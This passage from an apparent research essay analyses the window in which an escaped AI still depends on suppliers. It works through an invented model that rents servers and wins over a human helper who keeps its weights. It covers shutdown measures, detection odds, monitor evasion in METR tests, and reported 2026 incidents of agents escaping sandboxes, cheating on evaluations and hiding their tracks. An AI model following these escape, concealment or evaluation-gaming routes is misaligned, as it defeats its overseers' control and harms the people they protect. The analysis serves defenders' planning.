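Whether people could intervene during this interval depends partly on whether they could see the replacement industry being built. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, argues that conventional robot factories would be visible and open to attack before they were finished, so an AI would first need control of a country in which to build them. That seems right if a robot economy appeared suddenly. It is less convincing in a world where companies are already building data centres and robot plants openly, legally and as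 fast as they can, because people could mistake the AI's industry for part of the same commercial growth.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models mathematically how AIs' dependence on people can protect people. In the model, some AIs spend part of their resources on helping people, and others spend everything on copying themselves. Occasionally a failure hits many copies at once, and people restore some of them. If AIs cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so fewer AIs remain after each failure and they do less harm. Under the model's assumptions, AIs then cannot drive the number of people to zero. The protection weakens as AIs learn to repair themselves.

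It is also a low bar, since a human population can fare very badly without reaching zero. The model assumes that the AIs don't plan and that their behaviour spreads or dies out by natural selection. It therefore doesn't cover the case Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which an AI deliberately uses people's factories to become independent of people.

### How long the chips would last

The interval would be short for an AI whose chips wore out in a year, and estimates of chip life vary widely. AI Impacts gives five to seven years for a GPU. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reports one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke has collected evidence of longer lives. Google says it has eight-year-old chips of its own design running at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server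 with A100s, a GPU Nvidia first made in 2020. Much of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from companies that sell chips or cloud time.

How long a chip is worth money can be confused with how long it works. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* that a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks the big companies' hardware is worthless in as little as three years. That estimate is about what a chip can earn once better ones are on sale, and a chip that no company wants to rent can still run a model.

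An AI can also stretch its hardware by keeping spares. If it owns $N$ GPUs, needs $n$ of them at a time, and each lasts $L$ years in use, it can run for roughly

$$T \approx \frac{N}{n} \times L$$

years before it needs a new one. A model that fits on two GPUs and owns eight could leave six in their boxes. With chip lives of one to seven years, it would last between four and 28 years. A frontier-sized model that fills sixteen servers would need about 53 servers to last 20 years at six years each, which would cost some 13 million dollars at the invented price of 250,000 dollars a server. (The formula ignores power supplies and circuit boards, which fail too, and spares that go bad on the shelf.)

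An embargo on new chips would be a slow way to stop a small AI. It would be more effective at keeping the AI small, because without new hardware the AI could not run more copies than its existing machines hold or move to a larger model.

### Taking the machines or cutting the power

Defenders who know where the hardware is have quicker options. The police can carry the server out of the garage no matter who owns it, and a loyal Tomas can delay them only briefly. A frontier-sized AI would have more trouble hiding. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that its public *AI data centers* explorer covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Governments could station people at all of those sites, but not at the garages, which will never appear in such a list.

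Cutting the power works under the same condition. Backup generators need fuel, so a government can block deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. In the invented case, solar panels would keep the hardware running, but anyone close enough to cut the cable to the garage could also cut the cable from the panels.

### When nobody knows where to look

An AI that had spread to unknown machines in many countries would require a broader response. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States could in principle take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed an AI that threatens people on a large scale and can function without human maintainers. Such an AI is far more capable than the model in the garage, so his findings apply to the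 end of the interval or the time after it.

One measure is to set off nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land would take

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}^2}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2} = 150$$

explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment they would destroy. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large data centres may be better shielded than most places. Power grids are more exposed, so people might lose their electricity and the AI keep its computers. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and might respond to it as one.

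Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but there is no single off switch. Washington could stop traffic by withdrawing the routes it follows only if it controlled nearly all the large backbone companies, most of which are probably foreign. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is a somewhat easier target, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three in allied countries. But stored copies would keep it working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect everything, because there are over a thousand exchange points and about 600 undersea cables in service or planned. But disabling the ten or twenty largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

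Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. Every copy would still be running, and people would have to find them without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and traffic control.

The last measure is to fight the AI with software. One kind would copy itself from machine to machine and use up processing power the AI would otherwise use, and another would find and delete the AI. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative. A program able to beat the AI might need the same independence that made the AI dangerous, so people could lose control of it too. But defenders could give the program whole data centres to run in, while the AI would have only the computing power it could take.

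Vermeer concludes that none of the three is reliable, so prevention matters most, and that governments need to coordinate before a crisis. His study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one cluster of data centres, but he says they would probably be better where defenders can identify the targets. His pessimism therefore applies mostly to an AI that nobody can locate.

### What each step costs

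*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts such measures into three classes by the harm they do to everyone else. If an AI is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher recommends that defenders escalate from one class to the next and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. He reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two sources are not fully independent.

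| Class | What defenders shut down | An example from the invented case | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | The police take the server from Tomas's garage | Hardly anyone |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, robots | The model has copies under many names, so a cloud company closes a whole region | Every business that runs there |
| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Copies could be anywhere, so a government blacks out the country | Possibly billions, through lost food, water and medical care |

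Ownership by itself does not move the AI up this table. When the model moved from the cloud company to the garage, stopping it required a police visit instead of a cancelled rental, but both are Class 0. Stopping the AI becomes much harder when copies are in many places and defenders don't know which. Servers rented under a hundred false names could therefore be harder to clear than one server that the AI owns. Gruetzemacher calls the stage before this the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify.

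He suggests that defenders use a class of measures once the AI's damage is of about the same size as the damage the measures would do. The chance of success belongs in the sum as well. If $H$ is the harm that stopping the AI would prevent, $p$ the chance that the measure stops it, and $K$ the harm that the measure itself does, acting makes sense when

$$p \times H > K$$

Ending the AI's hardware rental costs little and is nearly certain to stop an AI with no other copies running. Suppose closing a whole cloud region would do 2 billion dollars of damage and had a one in five chance of success (both figures are invented). Closing the region would make sense only if the AI threatened more than 10 billion dollars of harm. An AI that stole a few million dollars a year could stay there indefinitely, even though defenders were able to close the region.

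Dormant copies could start again when the power and the network come back, which also lowers the chance of success. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a stage in which defenders remove the threat before lifting the restrictions. The only sure method he knows is to leave some restrictions in place permanently or replace the equipment, and he doubts that anyone would do this short of a near-existential disaster.

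People would still have some leverage over the AI once it owned its hardware, but using it would do more harm to everyone else. They would mostly lose the kind of leverage that lets one company close the AI's account without hurting anyone else. If the harm were great enough, the remaining leverage would be of little use. For example, a government gains little from being able to cut the AI's power by blacking out its own country if it is unwilling to do so.

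Gruetzemacher calls regaining control "impossible" only when people could not do it no matter what they sacrificed. Self-sufficiency is not a reliable sign that AIs have reached that point. They could reach it earlier by controlling the people who would have to order an attempt to regain control, and an army could still destroy a small self-sufficient population of AIs at a single known site.

Defenders can make a shutdown less harmful by preparing for it. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power stations keep a physical shut-off that no software can override, and that robots stop working unless people periodically renew their authorisation. He also wants governments to prepare food, medicine and backup power for a long shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order one if they expect the harm to be manageable. An AI considering a takeover might then take the threat of a shutdown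 seriously.

Preparation was at an early stage in the autumn of 2026. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior security officials and recommended an American response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. AI companies were building kill switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

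## How long the window might last and what sets its length

Lee forecasts that AIs could manage without any people in 50 years, and Cotra in ten or less. A defender who discovers the hypothetical model on its rented server needs an estimate measured in days or months, because the relevant window began when that model escaped.

The general window is the span of years in which no existing AI could free itself of revocable services. The individual window is the time one particular AI needs to do so once it starts acting on its own account. No individual window ends while the general window is open. For example, if the hypothetical model is too weak to win a loyal partner or save up for a server, it could run on the same rented machine for ten years, and the cloud company could still stop it on the last day. If a successor built in 2028 would need only 60 days to free itself, the general window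 would close in 2028, even if the successor never left its developer. If it did leave, defenders would have 60 days from that moment.

Segerie's guess of six months to five years and the much-quoted forecasts of 2026 are about the general window. Nobody has been able to measure an individual window, because no AI is known to have escaped and then gained control of its own infrastructure. Researchers have timed single steps, such as a model's spread from one machine to the next, but they supplied the machines, and no model had to find anyone like Tomas. All the day counts for the hypothetical model are therefore invented.

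### Which acquisition closes the window

Let $t_H$, $t_F$ and $t_P$ be the days on which the AI secures hardware, funds and a loyal partner. If it needs all three and none of them can replace another, the window closes when it secures the last:

$$T = \max(t_H,\; t_F,\; t_P)$$

If any one of them can replace the other two, the window closes with the first:

$$T = \min(t_H,\; t_F,\; t_P)$$

Suppose the model gets $5 million in Bitcoin on day 20, Tomas becomes loyal on day 60, and he installs a server in his garage on day 90. The two rules give day 90 and day 20.

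Day 20 is too early to mark the end of the window, because money cannot restart a model that has stopped. Even if the model had used the Bitcoin to spread to ten companies by day 30, it would still stop if all ten shut it down on the same afternoon.

Tomas matters more on day 60 if he has a copy of the weights at home, because he can restart the model after a complete stop. Two days' rent costs 960 dollars, and after that the model's income of 520 dollars a day covers the bill. If every cloud company turned him away, he could use the Bitcoin to buy a server. Refusals alone can no longer keep the model stopped, so the window closes on day 60. The garage server then prevents the interruption, but it didn't close the window.

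This result depends on the size of the model. If the model fits on one GPU, Tomas could run it without any Bitcoin, so the window closes once the AI has him as a partner. A frontier-sized model needs sixteen linked servers, which he could not pay for out of his wages, and the few companies that rent out such clusters could all refuse him. The first rule is closer to the truth for a model of that size.

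Both rules also assume that the AI keeps what it has. If the police arrested Tomas on day 70, before the garage server was running, the window would reopen and stay open until the model found someone else.

### How much of the window defenders can use

Defenders can't use the whole window, because they first have to find out that there is something to stop. The usable window is

$$U = T - (t_{notice} + t_{attribute} + t_{act})$$

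where $T$ is the day the window closes and $t_{notice}$ the day somebody notices that something is wrong. Attributing means establishing that the customer is an AI and finding its machines and accounts. Acting means getting the suppliers to cut it off, including any wait for a court order.

Suppose the window closes on day 60, the cloud company notices something odd on day 40, attribution takes 9 days and action takes 14:

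$$U = 60 - (40 + 9 + 14) = -3$$

The defenders finish on day 63, three days late. A cutoff on day 59 would have ended the model, but on day 63 it only interrupts the model for two days, until Tomas has it running somewhere else. Stopping it now takes a police visit. Detection took 40 of the 63 days, so defenders could save the most time there, but saving four days at any stage would have been enough.

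Real defenders would not know the closing day. If it could be any time between day 50 and day 100 with equal probability, defenders who finish on day 63 are in time with a probability of

$$\frac{100 - 63}{50} = 74\%$$

and each day they save adds two percentage points. Even defenders who expect to be too late therefore have reason to hurry.

Defenders' actions can also move the closing day. If the payment company froze Tomas's account on day 41, before anybody knew what the customer was, the model would learn that someone was suspicious and might bring forward its plans for Tomas by weeks. Defenders who trace every machine first avoid this, but the tracing uses up days of the window. The cloud company can do some of it quietly by recording which other machines the server connects to.

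### Fifty copies instead of one

The formula treats the AI as a single target. Suppose instead that it runs 50 copies and that defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percent. On average two or three copies would survive, and one may be enough if it can set up new ones. To have a 95 percent chance of a clean sweep, defenders would need to stop each copy with a probability of about 99.9 percent.

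However, the outcomes are probably not independent. Copies of one model behave alike, so whatever gave the first one away will help to find the others. They may also draw on one wallet or rent from the same company. Suppose ten companies host five copies each, and each company removes either all five or none. The chance of stopping everything is then

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If Tomas had rented all 50 servers from one company, it would be 95 percent.

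Shutting down some copies can also make the rest harder to stop. The first shutdowns may warn the remaining copies, and investigators who are busy with ten servers have less time for the other forty. The chance of stopping all fifty could then fall below 8 percent. An AI could try to make its copies independent by giving each its own accounts and human helper. But every extra helper might expose the AI, and copies that share nothing cannot send each other money or warnings.

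### What lengthens or shortens the individual window

An AI that works faster does not shorten its window in proportion, because much of the 60 days would go on waiting for other people. A bank takes days to approve an account, and Tomas won't become devoted to his employer any sooner because the employer types quickly. If 10 of the 60 days are the AI's own work and 50 are waiting, an AI ten times as fast needs

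$$\frac{10}{10} + 50 = 51\ \text{days}$$

Skill probably matters more. A skilled AI needs fewer attempts and can choose routes with less waiting. For example, an AI that breaks into a machine doesn't have to apply for access and wait for approval, which is one reason to expect shorter windows for AIs that are good at hacking.

Larger models are still more skilled, so the AIs best able to deceive a bank or win over a partner tend to need racks of expensive hardware. This helps defenders for now, but the advantage shrinks whenever a small model learns to do what only a large one could do before.

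The price of compute has a large effect because the hypothetical model's margin is thin. If the rent rose by 10 percent, to 528 dollars a day, the model would lose money. If the rent fell by half and the model's income and the server's price stayed the same, the model would keep 280 dollars a day and could save up for the 250,000-dollar server in about two and a half years instead of seventeen. Its income would probably fall too, though, since its competitors also pay for compute.

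The number of substitute suppliers determines how quickly the AI can replace one that has refused. Say an application to rent a server takes three days and succeeds one time in five. An AI that applies to one company after another will need 15 days on average. If it applies to ten at once, its chance of having a server after three days is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A frontier-sized model with only three suitable companies to ask would have a 49 percent chance of being accepted by at least one. Shared blacklists would reduce the odds because the companies would no longer decide independently. Each application also leaves a record, so an AI that applies to many companies quickly is easier to notice.

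### How quickly defenders remove criminals' machines

Defenders' response time is the one factor with a long record of measurements, though these come from ordinary crime. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) measured how long fake bank pages that collect customers' passwords stayed online. Ordinary pages lasted about 62 hours on average, and half were gone within about 20 hours.

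A year later, *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* compared how long several kinds of illegal site lasted. Sites that recruited "money mules", people who pass stolen money through their own accounts, lasted nearly 13 days on average. Moore and Clayton attributed the difference to incentives. A bank pays a specialist firm to remove fake pages that use its name, but recruitment sites harm banks in general, so no single bank hurries to remove them. The hypothetical model harms nobody in particular, and Tomas does much the same job as a mule, so the longer figure is probably the better guide to what would happen if someone reported the model without proof.

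A cloud company with proof that it was hosting an escaped AI might act within the hour, because an escaped AI is far more alarming than a fake bank page. The old figures on how long fake pages stay up are therefore only a loose guide to how quickly a company would act. They are almost no guide to attribution, because anyone can open a fake page and see what it is, while a rented server running a private program looks like thousands of others. The figures also measure how long a site lasts rather than how long the gang behind it keeps operating, and the gang can put up another page the same evening.

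Police operations against botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one operator's control, take much longer. German investigators opened their case against the Emotet botnet in August 2018, and an international operation seized its servers in January 2021. Emotet was spreading again that November. Much of the delay came from working out who was behind the network and coordinating several countries. A government worried about a rogue AI could act faster by seizing the servers first and building the case afterwards. Emotet's return is more worrying than the delay, because people who were still free rebuilt it, and a loyal partner with the weights on a disk could restart an AI in the same way.

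Cleaning hijacked machines can take years. Defenders cut off the Conficker botnet from its operators in 2009, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. Those machines did little harm because they no longer received the commands they depended on. A household device running its own small model might not need commands, so cleaning up would matter more, although each device would be very weak.

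### Longer tasks and the general window

The best-known evidence on the general window is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Freeing itself of its suppliers would be a very long task for an AI, so the time horizon is a rough sign of how soon one could do it.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete grows. Suppose an AI would need to do 60 days of human work to free itself, and the best model can manage two-day tasks. Task length would have to grow thirtyfold, which is about five doublings. That would take 20 months at one doubling every four months, or almost three years at the older rate of one every seven months.

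METR's measurements are rough for long tasks. In January METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate, and the trend depended somewhat on which tasks METR included. By June, cheating was also a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had evaluated in the same test software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

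In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

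To escape, an AI would need to be good at both taking over machines and choosing people it can trust. Installing a model on a new machine is easy to check, because the copy either responds or doesn't, so companies can train models on such tasks automatically. Judging whether a particular person will keep a secret for two years provides no such quick feedback. If this difference persists, AIs may become good at seizing machines well before they become good at choosing people, and the window of dependence would then close later than we would expect from progress on checkable tasks.

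In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the trend is altogether misleading. He cites data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier and AIs can complete only far shorter ones than the charts imply. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's data predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparably detailed figures.

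Naam's objection carries over well to an escaped AI, whose work would be at least as messy as a researcher's and would have to go on without a colleague to correct mistakes. But the general window closes when some AI could get free, and an 80 percent success rate is a much stricter standard than that. If each escaped AI had a 1 percent chance of freeing itself, the chance that at least one of a hundred would do so is

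$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

so the window could close while AIs were still unreliable by an employer's standards.

### Progress that speeds itself up

Extrapolations also fail if AI progress changes pace. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

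If the general window had four years left at the old pace, it would have about 2.1 years left at the new pace, or 1.4 to 2.7 years across the interval. This assumes that the ability to escape grows in step with benchmark scores, which is a guess. Outsiders also cannot check much of the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

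The finding still changed forecasts. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls his view an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are a few years away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a newsletter post on these forecasts, considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return during 2027.

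Takeover and the closing of the general window are different events, and either could come first. An AI might stop depending on its suppliers and operate in obscurity for years, or it might take control of a government while still running on its developer's machines. Christiano's six months is therefore not an estimate of how long defenders will be able to cut off an escaped AI.

### Amodei's six to twelve months

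Dario Amodei's warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is closer to the subject because it is about machines that an AI would hold against their owners' will. He imagines a swarm of agents about as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face in the summer, but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He was writing in September, so that means between March and September 2027. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no probability that such a swarm will appear.

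Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, collected replies from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought agents would not need to take over all of it, since breaking into a few widely used software providers would have worldwide effects. Both can be right if "take over" can mean disrupting many networks without controlling each one, and Dhamani herself asked what the phrase means in practice.

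John Thickstun said he would find fears of a takeover more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that models can replicate themselves on other systems, according to Gulf News. Palisade's tests on prepared targets provide some of that evidence, but not enough to support a date as early as March 2027.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, gave the reply most relevant to the dependence window. A traditional botnet costs its operator little to keep running, but an AI swarm also needs models and compute, a need Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that provides a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, while running an open model requires someone to pay for the processors.

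A swarm could avoid paying by running on the hijacked machines, but household devices are too weak to run capable agents. It would more plausibly rent or steal a few powerful servers and direct millions of weak machines from there. Defenders who found those servers could still stop the agents. They would then have to clean millions of infected machines that no longer receive orders, as after Conficker.

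## Whether anyone could tell that the window is still open

The defenders who cut the model off on day 63, three days late, would not have known they were late. The server would have gone offline just as it would have on day 59. They would have learned that the window had closed only when the model came back two days later, on a machine Tomas had found for it.

No single record can establish that an escaped AI still depends on its suppliers, because that depends on everything the AI has, including whatever nobody has found. Defenders might also want to establish that the AI is acting on its own account and that it is acquiring assets, and single records can help with both. A log entry showing that it copied out its weights unasked would be strong evidence that it is acting on its own account, and a rental contract would establish that it has acquired a server.

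### Why dependence is the hardest to establish

Suppose the cloud company discovers the hypothetical model and searches its server. The staff find the login for Tomas's account, months of invoices and a balance of 4,800 dollars. These findings suggest an AI with little money and one deceived helper, but the staff can't tell from the server whether a second person has a copy of the weights. Asking Tomas wouldn't settle this, because he knows only his own part.

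The problem gets worse when the question is about all escaped AIs. Imagine that there are 25, of which 20 are dependent and five are not. Defenders have an 80 percent chance of finding each dependent AI and a 10 percent chance of finding each independent one. On average they find 16 dependent AIs, and the chance that they find none of the independent ones is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

So in most such cases the defenders would have records of about sixteen AIs, all of which stopped when their suppliers cut them off. The defenders would naturally but wrongly conclude that the window was still open for all of them.

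Independent AIs may be harder to find because suppliers do much of the monitoring. When an AI moves to its own server, it disappears from the cloud company's records, just as it would if it had stopped running. It is also less likely to be reported if it works with loyal partners instead of people it has deceived.

An unsuccessful search is therefore only as reassuring as the search was good. If $\pi$ is the chance, before anyone looks, that an independent AI exists, and $d$ is the chance that a search would find it, the chance that one exists after the search has found nothing is

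$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

If $\pi$ is 10 percent and a search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting such an AI, but only to about 9 percent if it had a 10 percent chance.

If defenders could show that no existing model is capable of freeing itself, they would know without a search that the general window is still open. They would need good knowledge of what the strongest models can do, and the companies that build those models have most of it.

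### What each party sees

| Party | What it can see in the invented case | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model's reasoning and actions on the developer's own machines, and any large file that leaves them | What a copy does elsewhere |
| The cloud company | The customer's name, the payments, how busy the processors are, how much data goes in and out | Normally, what the program is and whom it works for |
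| The payment company | Income from a freelance marketplace, rent to a cloud company, a small fee to Tomas | Who does the programming |
| Tomas | Instructions by email, and invoices | The server, and anyone else his employer pays |
| The police | Whatever one of the others reports | Everything else |

Nothing in the middle column is suspicious by itself. Small software firms earn money from programming, rent servers and pay people to do paperwork. Someone who saw the marketplace's records and talked to Tomas for an hour might work out that this firm has no programmer. But the marketplace has no reason to talk to Tomas, and privacy law and business confidentiality limit what companies can tell each other about their customers.

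A government would not have complete information either. According to Smith and colleagues, current and former American officials who took part in RAND's crisis exercise noted that the US government could see little of a rogue AI's behaviour for itself and would depend on the owners of the affected networks.

The hired worker has the least technical evidence but deals with the AI directly. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a test from before GPT-4's release in 2023, in which the model hired someone through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a picture puzzle meant to keep bots out of a website. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker's suspicion was correct, but the worker had no way to check it and little reason to pursue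 it over a small job.

### Ten accounts among ten million

Providers could search for escaped AIs automatically, but the numbers work against them. Suppose a cloud company has 10 million accounts and rogue AIs run ten of them. Its detector flags 95 percent of the rogue accounts and, by mistake, 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. The real alerts and the false ones number

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \qquad\qquad 9{,}999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000$$

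The company gets about 10,000 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are real. The detector sounds excellent, but more than 99.9 percent of its alerts are false.

If each alert takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take 5,000 hours. Five full-time analysts would need 25 weeks, and the average alert would wait about 12 weeks. The hypothetical model needed 60 days to free itself, so its window might well close before anyone checked the alert.

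If a second check had the same error rates but used a different kind of evidence, such as bank records, about 9 of the 10 rogue accounts would fail both checks, along with about 10 innocent ones. Staff could review those 19 accounts in a day or two.

That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Many companies now let AI agents run parts of their business, and such a company may look odd to its cloud provider and its bank for the same reason. If that describes half of the 10,000 innocent accounts, the second check would still leave about 5,000 false alarms. Nobody can measure the 95 percent either, because there are no confirmed cases of an AI running itself on a rented server to test a detector on.

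Developers see much more of what their models do, but they have a similar problem. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks taken from its employees' real work. In about one task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to the model being overeager and reading instructions too permissively.

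If employees gave the model 100,000 tasks a day (an invented figure), it would take about 250 such actions daily. An agent that uploads a file to an unapproved service to finish its task leaves much the same log entry as one that does so for its own purposes. To tell the two apart, somebody has to work out why the agent uploaded the file.

### What METR could establish about the strongest models

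METR's Frontier Risk Report is the closest thing to evidence that no existing model could free itself. METR assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval for any confidential facts, and then wrote the public report.

METR assessed whole companies rather than individual products, so the exercise covered unreleased models. This matters because those models could also close the general window.

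METR tested agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An AI would need all three skills to stay free while people were looking for it.

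METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. METR's report covers 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

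To test the safeguards, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to defeat such monitors. This protection wouldn't work if a model escaped to a server rented in Tomas's name, because nobody would be reading its reasoning there.

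METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones. This is decent evidence that the general window was open in March 2026, although METR asked a slightly different question, whether a deployment could survive inside a company that controls the machines and can read the logs. An AI on rented servers would face defenders who know far less, so an AI that failed METR's test might still do better outside. But it would have to pay for its computing, while an agent using its developer's processors does not.

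METR acknowledges the limits of the exercise. It let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions, and marked a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it. One reader commented under the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

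By November the assessment was also eight months old, and METR had tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its autumn study at Anthropic was about the pace of research, not rogue deployments. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. The post also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration shows up only when one counts the companies' unreleased models. Public models were therefore the wrong basis for judging whether the general window was still open.

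### How long people took to notice in 2026

Most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were in training or under test, where people were supposed to be watching them, but the developers still often learned of incidents late.

| Incident | When agents acted | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure | Delay from the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July | 9 days until OpenAI traced it |
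| Portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | The company responsible learned of it in August | The Australian government heard on 10 September | 44 to 74 days until the company knew, 84 until the government did |
| Breaches of three organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, by late July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days until disclosure |
| ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency | 2025 | A cloud firewall flagged it | A research paper in December 2025 | Unknown |

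Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with each other and coordinated the attack over several days, with hundreds eventually taking part. Hugging Face went public four days before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. This fits METR's finding that agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, because investigators found the source within days, although they started only after the attack was over.

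Alibaba's case shows that a supplier can help by raising an alarm. A firewall can detect forbidden traffic but not why a program sent it, so someone with access to the training records has to work out that an agent was responsible. A network traffic alarm also alerted the UK AI Security Institute to its agents' unauthorised actions.

In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

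The broadest count comes from Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the company's ledger lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, which Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, said "might as well be two years". Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 percent named the exact model and version.

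Manifold has a commercial interest, but this kind of count probably understates the delays. A ledger that ends on 30 October can include an incident from 1 August only if the company disclosed it within 90 days. August incidents disclosed after the ledger ends are missing from it, and incidents that nobody ever discovers will never be counted.

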